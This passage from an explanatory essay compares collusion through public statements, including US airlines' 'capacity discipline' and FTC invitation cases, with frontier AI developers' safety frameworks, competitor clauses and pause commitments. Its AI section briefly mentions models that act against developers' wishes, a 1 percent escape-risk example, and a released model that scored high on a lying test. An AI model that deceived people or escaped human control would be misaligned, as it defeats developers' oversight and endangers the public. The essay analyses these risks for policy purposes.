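This kind of collusion can increase the total gains from trade. In the example, a low-cost seller would accept an offer of 30 about 55 percent of the time and an offer of 60 about 77 percent of the time, so more worthwhile sales take place. But the buyer pays 60 for a unit it could have bought for 30, and some buyers end up with a higher-cost seller, which reduces the gain.

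The model requires enough buyers to negotiate with only one seller, because otherwise no seller would gain by announcing low costs and buyers would learn nothing from the announcements. It also assumes that buyers take part only once and do not see past prices. Industrial customers who buy every year might become suspicious if both list prices were always high. Harrington and Ye suggest that coordinating list prices may be enough where pressure on prices comes mainly from buyers' bargaining, but that sellers would need to coordinate final prices where it comes mainly from rivals.

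More importantly for the question of private talks, the authors assume that the sellers are already colluding and do not explain how they reached an understanding. Some of their examples involved secret agreements. In one, more than forty air cargo companies coordinated fuel surcharges from 1999 to 2006, and guilty pleas led to fines of about $3 billion. The model shows how coordinated announcements can raise prices, but not that firms can arrange this coordination in public.

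### Students, managers and other industries

Managers may be better than students at colluding through limited messages. Waichman, Requate and Siang (2014), in *Communication in Cournot competition*, ran experimental markets in which students or managers chose how much to produce. Students colluded slightly better when they could communicate freely than when limited to standard messages, but managers behaved similarly under both. With standard messages, managers also produced less than students, which suggests they restrained competition more. Experiments with students may therefore underestimate what companies can achieve through announcements. Even so, two firms colluded more than three did.

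The students in the Chapman experiment could also discuss prices without risk of punishment. In another laboratory study, *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion*, participants talked less openly about fixing prices and relied more on indirect messages when they could be penalised. Real companies face such penalties, so they have more reason than the Chapman students to become good at coordinating indirectly.

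The vitamins industry was unusually favourable to collusion. Products had fewer than five producers on average, and the four largest typically made 97 percent of sales, according to Connor. The products were chemically identical, and buyers needed them even at higher prices. Yet six of the sixteen cartels collapsed in 1994 or 1995, even though their members met regularly. In vitamin C, Chinese producers outside the cartel had suddenly expanded. Igami and Sugaya estimate that cost differences between members generally make a cartel less stable, which is consistent with the laboratory results.

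Industries with less favourable conditions would probably find it even harder to coordinate through announcements alone. But vitamin makers had an unusual need for meetings, because they could not see one another's prices and had to exchange sales figures instead. Airlines could see every published fare within a day or two, so the vitamins cartels are a poor guide to how much private talk companies need when they can easily observe one another.

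## Airline seat capacity: restraint announced on investor calls

By 2009, US airline executives were telling investors how few seats they planned to add, a different kind of announcement from the fare filings the government had challenged in 1992. They called the policy "capacity discipline", which meant letting seats grow more slowly than demand, or not at all. They often discussed it on earnings calls, where a company's managers present quarterly results and answer financial analysts' questions, and rival airlines could listen to these calls.

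Passengers sued American, Delta, Southwest and United in 2015, alleging that the four had agreed to limit seats from January 2009 to mid-2015 in order to raise fares. Delta and United are still fighting the case, and no jury has heard it. Most of the public evidence comes from Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly's 2023 opinion in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), which sets out both sides' accounts.

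### Why firms can coordinate on seats as well as fares

If demand stays the same, fewer seats mean higher fares. Suppose two airlines fly a route on which the fare that fills every seat is $300 minus $1 for each seat the two offer, and that flying costs them nothing.

| Seats offered by A | Seats offered by B | Fare | A's revenue | B's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
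| 75 | 100 | $125 | $9,375 | $12,500 |
| 75 | 75 | $150 | $11,250 | $11,250 |

If Airline A cuts seats alone, it loses $625 and B gains $2,500. If both cut, each gains $1,250. But if B cuts, A could earn about $12,650 by expanding to 112 seats instead, so each airline needs some assurance that the other will also cut.

The airlines could also reach the last row without any coordination. If each seat costs $75 to fly, two airlines that choose their capacity independently will each offer 75 seats, and the fare will be $150. Someone who sees only fewer seats and higher fares cannot tell whether costs have risen or the airlines are coordinating. Jet fuel prices did rise by 60 percent from early 2007 to the third quarter of 2008, as a severe recession was reducing demand. In 2008, United's chief financial officer said the industry had to shrink to recover its fuel costs, and called this "Econ.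 101."

Capacity has some advantages over fares as a subject for public signals. Airlines constantly change thousands of fares, but an executive can describe a whole network's growth with one percentage. Airlines also publish their schedules about 330 days before departure, so rivals can see many expansions coming, although the schedules often change. The passengers' economist, Russell Mangum, said that restraint on capacity need not be uniform. An airline that raises its fares much more than its rivals may lose customers to them, whereas any reduction in seats helps raise fares for everyone.

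### What the airlines said and did

In July 2010 American's chief executive, Gerard Arpey, told investors that "overall industry capacity should not grow faster than gross domestic product". That December Delta's president, Ed Bastian, promised to keep Delta's growth within GDP growth and forecast an increase of 1 to 3 percent for 2011. United's executives used the same benchmark in 2013 and 2014. The passengers say that the airlines had settled on GDP growth as a limit by late 2010. The airlines reply that GDP is a good predictor of demand for travel, which Mangum himself accepted.

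The passengers also point to signs that the airlines agreed. They say that Southwest's chief executive reassured the other airlines at an investor conference in March 2009 that Southwest would also limit its capacity. Six days later Scott Kirby, president of US Airways, which later merged with American, said that Southwest had become less eager to grow and was now more "rational competition".

The airlines kept to the supposed limit only loosely. From 2011 to 2015, at least one of the four increased its capacity faster than GDP grew in every year except 2012. Across all four airlines and five years, however, growth exceeded the limit in only 6 of 20 cases, and in four of those the excess was less than one percentage point. The two larger excesses were both Southwest's, one in the year it merged with another airline and the other in 2015, when the government began investigating.

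Over the whole period, GDP grew by 11.1 percent while the four airlines' combined capacity fell by 3.3 percent. Other airlines grew by 33.7 percent from a small base. If the four began with 80 to 85 percent of domestic seats, total capacity would have risen by roughly 2 to 4 percent. The smaller airlines replaced the seats the four had removed, but total capacity still grew much less than the economy. This slow growth could reflect restraint or weak demand, since passenger traffic did not return to its pre-recession level until the end of 2012.

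There is less evidence that the airlines punished one another. In 2010 a newspaper reported that Delta was taking aircraft out of desert storage. On its next earnings call, US Airways told an analyst worried about a "growth binge" that "it won't be us". Delta said the aircraft were replacements, and in October its chief executive said that growth had to stay below GDP and that airlines should not worry about "chasing share". From 2013 to 2015, however, Delta expanded at its rivals' hubs despite harsh criticism from analysts. Delta says that nobody retaliated and that it never backed down. The passengers say that the criticism was a form of discipline, and that Delta offset much of the growth by shrinking elsewhere. Even if the criticism was discipline, it was weaker than American's response in 1989, when American cut fares on a Delta route until Delta gave in.

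### Comparing routes with the calls

Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, tested whether airlines' talk of capacity discipline was related to the number of seats they offered. They studied earnings calls from the end of 2002 onward and coded each one for whether executives raised capacity discipline, either by using the phrase or by talking about keeping capacity in line with demand or GDP in a way that meant the same thing.

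In a ProMarket article about an earlier version of the paper, the authors reported that the topic came up in 54 percent of the legacy carriers' calls. Legacy carriers are the airlines that existed before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

The paper then tests, for each route, whether all the legacy carriers serving it had talked about capacity discipline. Suppose that American and Delta raise the topic one quarter but United does not. A route that only American and Delta serve would meet this test, while a route served by American and United would not. Each call covers a whole company, but the result can differ between routes because different airlines serve them.

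Airlines offered about 2 percent fewer seats on a route when all its legacy carriers had discussed limiting capacity on investor calls. Falling national demand is unlikely to explain the difference, because a national recession would also reduce seats on routes where one legacy carrier had stayed silent. The estimate also accounts for lasting differences between routes and for changes that affected an airline's whole network in a given quarter.

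A second innocent explanation is that each airline was honestly telling investors about cuts it had decided on by itself. If so, an airline should have cut seats after its own statements, whatever its rivals had said. Aryal and colleagues found a reduction only when the legacy carriers raised the topic at the same time.

This is strong evidence that the calls carried information about coordinated restraint, although demand could have happened to weaken on just the routes where all the carriers had spoken. It is weaker evidence of an illegal agreement, because an airline that hears its rivals promise restraint may decide on its own that it can safely hold back, which would be conscious parallelism. The effect is also small, as one would expect if statements about a whole network only slightly changed what airlines believed about one another on each route.

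### The government's inquiry and the passengers' lawsuit

The Justice Department sent the four airlines formal demands for information on 30 June 2015. News of the inquiry led passengers to sue within days. The press reported in January 2017 that the department had decided to take no action, but the private case continued.

Kollar-Kotelly had refused to dismiss the case in October 2016 because, at that stage, the passengers had "sufficiently pled parallel conduct". Carrier Management (2016) reported that she reached the same conclusion about Southwest, even though it flew only one type of aircraft and had a "limited ability" to reduce capacity.

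Southwest then settled for $15 million and American for $45 million, according to the aviation news service ch-aviation. Kollar-Kotelly approved both settlements in May 2019, but the money won't be paid out until the claims against Delta and United are over. In 2021, the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed an appeal by two objectors because the approval was not yet a final judgment (*In re: Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation*).

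Delta and United asked Judge Kollar-Kotelly to rule for them without a trial. To get to trial, the passengers needed evidence tending to exclude the possibility that the airlines had acted independently. The passengers' lawyers had admitted in 2019 that there was "no smoking gun", but the judge refused the airlines' request in September 2023 because she thought a jury could reasonably infer an agreement from the evidence as a whole.

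Her reasoning relied on both economics and the airlines' statements. As in the example above, an airline that cuts seats alone normally loses customers, so the policy made more sense if airlines with most of the market followed it together. The airlines had also continued it after fuel prices stabilised and demand recovered. She accepted the passengers' argument that the airlines had exchanged assurances on hundreds of occasions and that these statements were "useless to consumers". She cited the estate agents' dinner at which Foley announced his new commission as an example of a conspiracy inferred from statements.

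The passengers also relied on evidence other than public statements. American, Delta and United had exchanged weekly traffic reports through a trade association, which the airlines admitted were not public. Delta's former general counsel, Ben Hirst, described direct and indirect messages from the head of US Airways in August and October 2010, which he saw as attempts to influence Delta's prices and capacity. He also thought some stock analysts were passing on messages for other airlines. Hirst said he had demanded an end to these contacts and that Delta made its own decisions. The passengers argued that his account supported their case.

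This makes the ruling less useful as a guide to public announcements alone. It also helps explain why these passengers got further than those who sued over AirTran and Delta's baggage fees and lost at the same stage. The main public evidence in the baggage case was a few remarks on earnings calls, while the passengers here had years of repeated statements and evidence of private contacts.

Delta and United asked for permission to appeal the order immediately, arguing that two of its legal rulings conflicted with precedent from every federal appeals circuit (Kim, *Delta, United Seek Fast Appeal Of DC Judge's Price-Fix Order*, 2023). Kollar-Kotelly refused two years later, saying that the airlines had described her rulings inaccurately and that disagreeing with the rulings was not a sufficient reason for an early appeal (MLex, *United, Delta denied quick appeal in US price-fixing case over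 domestic airfare*, 2025). The two airlines therefore still face a possible trial, more than ten years after the first complaint.

### Invitations that nobody accepted

The passengers have to prove an agreement because they sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not have to prove one when it acted over Valassis's earnings call, because it alleged that the invitation itself violated Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, regardless of how News America responded.

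To explain why remarks to investors were an invitation to collude, the FTC said that Valassis had given details analysts would not ordinarily receive, had stated its terms precisely, and would not have spoken that way unless it expected News America to be listening. These points also address the test from the Ethyl case, in which an appeals court had asked for evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. But Valassis accepted an order in 2006 without a trial, so no court decided whether the points were sufficient.

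In 2010 the FTC took the same approach to U-Haul, which had 54 percent of the American market for one-way truck rentals, compared with 15 percent for its nearest rival, Budget. Harrington describes internal memos in which U-Haul's chief executive, Joe Shoen, told regional managers to price above or below Budget, and in either case to "LET BUDGET KNOW". Shoen wanted both companies to charge more, so matching Budget's low prices would not have helped.

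On an earnings call in February 2008, Shoen said that U-Haul was trying to act as a price leader without giving away market share. He also said that competitors had trouble seeing what U-Haul was doing because there were so many combinations of origin and destination. Budget could learn of the strategy from a public statement more easily than from thousands of separate prices. Shoen suggested that he would wait for a response, but said that "if it starts to affect share I'm going to respond". There was no evidence that Budget accepted the invitation to coordinate, and U-Haul settled by agreeing to an order that barred it from making further invitations.

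Customers can lose money even when an invitation to collude fails, because the company that makes it may already have raised its own prices. One U-Haul customer sued on that basis and cited a study suggesting an overcharge of at least 10 percent. A lower court dismissed the suit, an appeals court revived it, and the parties settled in 2013. Deterrence is a second reason to act against failed invitations, since a company that risks nothing by asking can keep asking until a rival agrees.

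A Dutch case offers rare evidence of how a rival interpreted such a message. In May 2009 an executive of the mobile phone company KPN told a trade journal that KPN was happy with its market share and would carefully start raising prices, but would "have to make other plans" if it lost too many customers. Managers at T-Mobile discussed the interview, and an internal email referred to a "dilemma" given T-Mobile's ambition to grow. Harrington points out that a simple price rise by KPN would have given T-Mobile an easy chance to win customers. T-Mobile faced a dilemma only if it understood that KPN wanted it to hold back too. The companies later promised the Dutch competition authority not to announce price increases until they had made a final decision in writing.

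### Searching for collusion in company statements

Regulators cannot read every earnings call. *Public Communication and Collusion* (Duso, Harrington and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to search them by computer, using about 367,000 transcripts from 15,000 listed companies between 2004 and 2022.

The researchers listed words connected with strategy ("price", "capacity") and with competition ("competitor", "industry"). They paired these with words that express an intention, call for action or describe the market ("will", "raise", "discipline"). After adding and removing some pairs by hand, they had 108 pairs about strategy, such as "rational pricing", and 503 about competition, such as "industry should". The program counts how often a company uses these pairs and combines the result with the same measure for its competitors, because it is more suspicious when a group of rivals all talk this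 way than when one company does.

Companies often talked about strategy but less often about competition, which is why the second list is useful. The program flagged a March 2021 remark by a Lufthansa executive, who said that the airline wanted to "avoid the price war" and that capacity discipline by leading carriers would help them all. It also flagged a 2022 remark by Kofola, a Czech drinks company, that its competitors should also raise prices because they faced the same energy costs. The researchers do not accuse any of these companies of collusion. Such remarks can be hard to judge, since Kofola said what its rivals should do but gave a real outside reason for it.

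A list of word pairs will miss some invitations. The researchers removed "reduce price", for example, because it usually describes competition, so those words will not trigger a flag when an executive says "we should not reduce the price". The program will also flag many harmless remarks, and even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when illegal invitations are rare. Suppose one call in a thousand contained an invitation, and a program caught 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. Among 367,000 calls, it would find about 330 invitations but also flag more than 18,000 innocent calls. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged calls would contain an invitation. Requiring several competitors to use similar language should reduce the false alarms, but Duso and colleagues still leave the final judgement to officials who read the statements.

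The European Commission used early results from this work before it inspected makers of replacement tyres in 2024, which it suspected of coordinating prices, possibly with the help of public statements. Geza Sapi, one of the researchers, is an economist at the Commission and worked on the investigation. According to Duso and colleagues, it was the first investigation the Commission had opened based only on its own screening of public data.

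The French tyre maker Michelin challenged the inspection in court. In July 2025 the EU's General Court held that the screening had provided enough indications of collusion to justify the inspection. That requires much less evidence than proving a violation, and the investigation was still open that October. Its outcome may show whether suspicious public statements usually have private contacts behind them, which the text search cannot show by itself.

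### The need to be candid with investors

Delta and United say they talked about capacity because investors insisted on it. Many investors blamed the airline bankruptcies of the 2000s, which had wiped out shareholders, on excessive growth. Afterwards, analysts treated capacity plans as central to their recommendations. They asked about them on every earnings call the defendants held from early 2007 to late 2019, and United calculated that 38 percent of its allegedly conspiratorial statements were answers to such questions. JetBlue and Alaska, which the passengers did not accuse, made similar statements.

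A company cannot easily tell investors about its plans without telling its rivals. Under Regulation FD, an American securities rule, a company that gives important information to selected analysts or shareholders must also make it public. Punishing executives for what they say on earnings calls could therefore leave investors knowing less and make it more expensive for companies to raise money.

This is a good defence of statements about a company's own plans, such as Bastian's forecast of 1 to 3 percent growth, which helped investors estimate Delta's profits. It is a weaker defence of Arpey's view that the whole industry should grow no faster than GDP. Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors, but it does not generally require them to publish forecasts, let alone recommend what their competitors should do. Even the passengers' expert on securities law, Adam Pritchard, thought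 the airlines' voluntary disclosures were consistent with both informing investors and signalling to rivals.

When one airline announced that it would add seats, the share prices of all airlines could fall, so a fund that owned several of them had reason to want restraint from the whole industry. Kollar-Kotelly noted that what benefits airlines and their investors differs from what benefits consumers. Pressure from investors may explain why executives kept promising restraint, but those promises could still harm passengers.

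Two studies cited by Harrington and his co-authors also suggest that some disclosure serves purposes other than informing investors. Bourveau, She and Zaldokas (2020) found that when governments became better at catching secret cartels, companies made more statements on earnings calls that could help them coordinate. Kepler (2021) found that competitors with private channels of communication relied less on public disclosure. Investors' need for information does not obviously depend on cartel enforcement or on whether competitors can communicate privately.

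The airlines had used the phrase "capacity discipline" before 2009, which supports their claim that it was an ordinary business term. But the passengers counted only 39 uses in the twelve years before the alleged conspiracy, or about 3 a year, and 230 during its six and a half years, or about 35 a year. The earlier count comes from a list of examples compiled by the airlines' expert and may be incomplete.

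The airlines largely stopped using the phrase "capacity discipline" after the Justice Department began its inquiry. Delta's chief executive said in January 2016 that the company did not comment on its future actions "with respect to competitive dynamics in the marketplace". The passengers saw this as a sign of guilt, while United compared it to an ordinary compliance policy. Mangum found that fares and profits began to fall within months of the inquiry, but fuel had been getting cheaper since late 2014 and Delta was receiving aircraft it had ordered earlier. Scott Kirby, by then at United, said he had "learned not to use the word 'capacity discipline'", but this is little evidence of how United was choosing its capacity.

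## Published AI safety frameworks: what they promise and what rivals can see

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have described their restraint in published safety frameworks that are often about twenty pages long, whereas airline executives usually described theirs in a sentence or two on an investor call. Several frameworks contain competitor clauses, which make a developer's safeguards or pauses depend on what its rivals do.

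### How a framework works

A framework sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer tests whether any of its models has reached the threshold. If one has, the developer must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better security against theft of the model. A developer that cannot do this must hold back the release and, in some cases, stop developing the model.

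OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows these steps most clearly. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the laboratory work itself once someone connects it to the equipment. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

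OpenAI can therefore end the halt on its own by specifying the safeguards. In August 2026 it suspected that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. By then it had defined stricter security rules, let some Astra work that met them continue, and paused much of the rest. An outsider would struggle to tell whether this was the halt the framework requires.

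Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". Each is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks. Version 3.0 of the company's framework, from September 2025, has levels for misuse, automated AI research and models that act against their developers' wishes.

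Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has a looser structure. For each of four thresholds, it lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself and the more demanding measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take. For example, Anthropic recommends that the developer of a model that could automate AI research make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting this standard alone.

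### Why the frameworks look alike

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first version |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its first version, and sixteen companies promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul |
| October 2024 | Anthropic broadens its competitor clause |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publish frameworks, xAI publishes a draft, and Google DeepMind adds a competitor clause |
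| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a competitor clause |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause |

By December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. The companies may have been matching one another's policies, as Westinghouse matched General Electric's pricing rules, but there are two other good explanations for the similarity.

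Shared advice and government pressure, rather than coordination, could explain why AI companies published similar safety frameworks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, before any company had one. Four companies published frameworks in February 2025, which would look suspicious in a price-fixing case. But xAI's deadline under the Seoul commitments fell in the same month, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies.

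The companies have also copied one another openly. OpenAI notes in its framework that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework informed OpenAI's own criteria for choosing risks. On the web page where it records changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it wanted to offer an example for other companies to draw on.

Competitor clauses are the best evidence that developers matched one another's frameworks. Three leading developers added or broadened these clauses within about six months, even though the Seoul commitments covered thresholds and safeguards, not exceptions to them. But the developers faced the same competition and may have reached the idea independently.

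### Clauses that loosen safeguards

Anthropic's 2023 framework allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. The October 2024 version went much further, saying that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would be small, and promised to press the American government to regulate.

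OpenAI set more conditions. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still allows weaker security for a model if less secure public models are at least as capable.

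In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) accept that the reasoning has some appeal. If a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, one developer's strict safeguards may protect nobody. But they doubt that a developer can establish the facts, because rivals keep some safeguards confidential and testing a released model does not reveal all of them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was not sure whether even its own model had crossed a threshold. A developer under competitive pressure may also underestimate its rivals' safeguards, since it gains from doing so.

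They add that an airline could hardly persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### How one lax release could loosen two frameworks

Suppose developers A, B and C have equally capable models. People try to use these models for something dangerous 1,000 times a month: 100 times with A's, 500 with B's and 400 with C's. Each developer blocks 90 percent of the attempts on its own model. A then releases a model that blocks only 40 percent.

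B has a clause like OpenAI's and uses it to lower its rate to 60 percent, which is still more protective than A's. C had ignored A because few people use A's model, but it cannot ignore B, so it uses its own clause to lower its rate to 50 percent.

| | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's release | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100 |
| After A's release | 40% | 90% | 90% | 150 |
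| After B responds | 40% | 60% | 90% | 300 |
| After C responds | 40% | 60% | 50% | 460 |

A's release adds 50 successful attempts a month, and the two responses add another 310. C is now less strict than B, but it can still say it is more protective than A.

B and C could defend loosening if dangerous users would have moved to A's model anyway. If all of them had moved, 600 attempts would have succeeded there, no matter how strict B and C had stayed. The argument therefore depends on how easily people switch. Williams and colleagues think that switching is probably easy in most cases, but that some people might not know about the more permissive model or might find it hard to use. Others might combine two models with different strengths and do more harm than they could with either alone.

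The argument is weaker still for accidents. People who receive bad medical advice from a chatbot did not go looking for the least careful one, so each developer that lowers its safeguards exposes more people to harm. Risk also grows with each developer if models might escape human control. For example, if each risky model has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, a second one almost doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

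OpenAI's condition about overall risk should stop B from responding in this example, since B's response doubles the number of successful attempts. But B itself judges whether the condition is met, and it has to estimate how many users would switch.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic explained that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

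Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to accept a commercially devastating slowdown while its rivals kept building. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

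He identifies a problem that General Electric did not have. GE's refund clause made discounts expensive, and customers could check prices against its price book. An AI developer, however, measures its own models, and the measurements require judgement. A harsher consequence for crossing a threshold makes the promise more valuable to rivals, but also gives the developer more reason to conclude that its model has not crossed it.

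The new policy contains three commitments tied to competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that can automate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
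| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that case | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay applies if several developers are close together and one of them is careless. That may well be the most likely situation, and the one in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover.

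Anthropic went somewhat further in a later essay on AI systems that build their own successors. It wrote that if other developers near the frontier verifiably paused, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". The word "expect" makes this weaker than a promise. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the statement as a market leader publicly saying it is prepared to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors do the same. The statement has the same conditional form as Valassis's offer to return to its old price, although Anthropic's stated purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

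### Settling terms and signalling assent

Rivals can read what each developer says it will do. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and lists the changes in a dated log. But the developers have not adopted common thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, while Anthropic's corresponding threshold includes AI that plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic also has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the area in which Astra reached OpenAI's highest level.

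General Electric made thousands of possible prices comparable by multiplying all of them by 0.76. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a similar approach for AI, with "common limits" based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expected important new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, fell to about 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

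However, the figure depends on how a developer divides up text. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic uses more of them per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second appears to have reached Pachocki's range, even though it predicts the passage no better than the first.

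Developers could agree on a standard text and unit, but when Anthropic published its own loss figures in December, Kaplan also objected that perplexity measures a model after its initial training and misses later improvements. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. A limit on initial training alone could push developers to do more later training, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki had proposed using other measurements as well, which any workable limit would need.

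Developers could show assent by adopting each other's rules, as Westinghouse did when it introduced its own refund clause. They have borrowed thresholds and reports from one another, but this reflects agreement about how to write a framework more than a willingness to hold back together. Anthropic's second commitment comes closer to assent, because it takes effect when competitors show they have strong safeguards.

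### Observing compliance and responding to a breach

Rivals can see when a developer releases a model, test it themselves, and read its system card, which describes the developer's tests and safeguards. They cannot see which models a developer is training or how its staff are using an unreleased one. This matters because some of the most important promises are about development, and because a model that speeds up AI research can give its owner an advantage before anyone outside knows it exists.

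In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and had put its largest planned run of that training on hold. The two-week pause was already over. Without the announcement, rivals would probably not have noticed, since a short pause looks like an ordinary delay from outside. They would have had just as much trouble noticing if OpenAI had promised to pause but kept training.

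Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. It also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Anthropic makes that decision itself, so a rival that doubts its judgement may have to wait for the next regular report. Airlines, by contrast, could usually see a rival's new fare within a day or two.

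Outside evaluators could shorten the wait. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Anthropic will have an outsider review its Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Evaluators with this access could tell rivals whether a developer was keeping a promise and still protect its technical secrets. But they would need to check promises about pausing as well as the safety of particular models.

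Competitor clauses also give developers a crude way to respond to a rival's breach. A developer that saves money by weakening its safeguards loses some of its advantage if its rivals weaken theirs too, so the threat of that response may discourage it. But carrying out the threat puts the public at greater risk, whereas American could punish Delta by cutting fares, which benefited passengers. OpenAI's clause also limits the punishment, because the company promises to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to.

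### Whether developers follow their frameworks

The frameworks were already under strain before the Astra announcement. Gallagher describes several disputes, most of which outsiders could identify from public documents.

In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that scored above 50 percent on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent. The company said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. This is the clearest of the cases because xAI had chosen both the test and the limit.

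OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it High for cyberattacks. Critics said this rating should have triggered safeguards against a model acting on its own goals. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

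The same month, Google released an updated version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when performance materially improves. A spokesperson said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

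In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal. The larger question is whether compliance means much if a company can remove a commitment before it has to act on it.

The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and the companies dispute most of its findings. But the disputes show how hard enforcement would be, because a rival could not safely respond to a breach if it could not tell whether a company had broken a rule or interpreted it in its own favour. The examples also all involve released models or evaluations that the company itself disclosed, so they reveal little about compliance inside the companies.

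### What disclosure laws add

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow frameworks. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached.

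These rules make a framework more than a statement of intent, because a developer can face a penalty for ignoring it. They also ensure that rivals have a published framework to read. However, the largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company like OpenAI, valued at about $730 billion. The laws also leave developers to write their own standards and, for the most part, check their own compliance.

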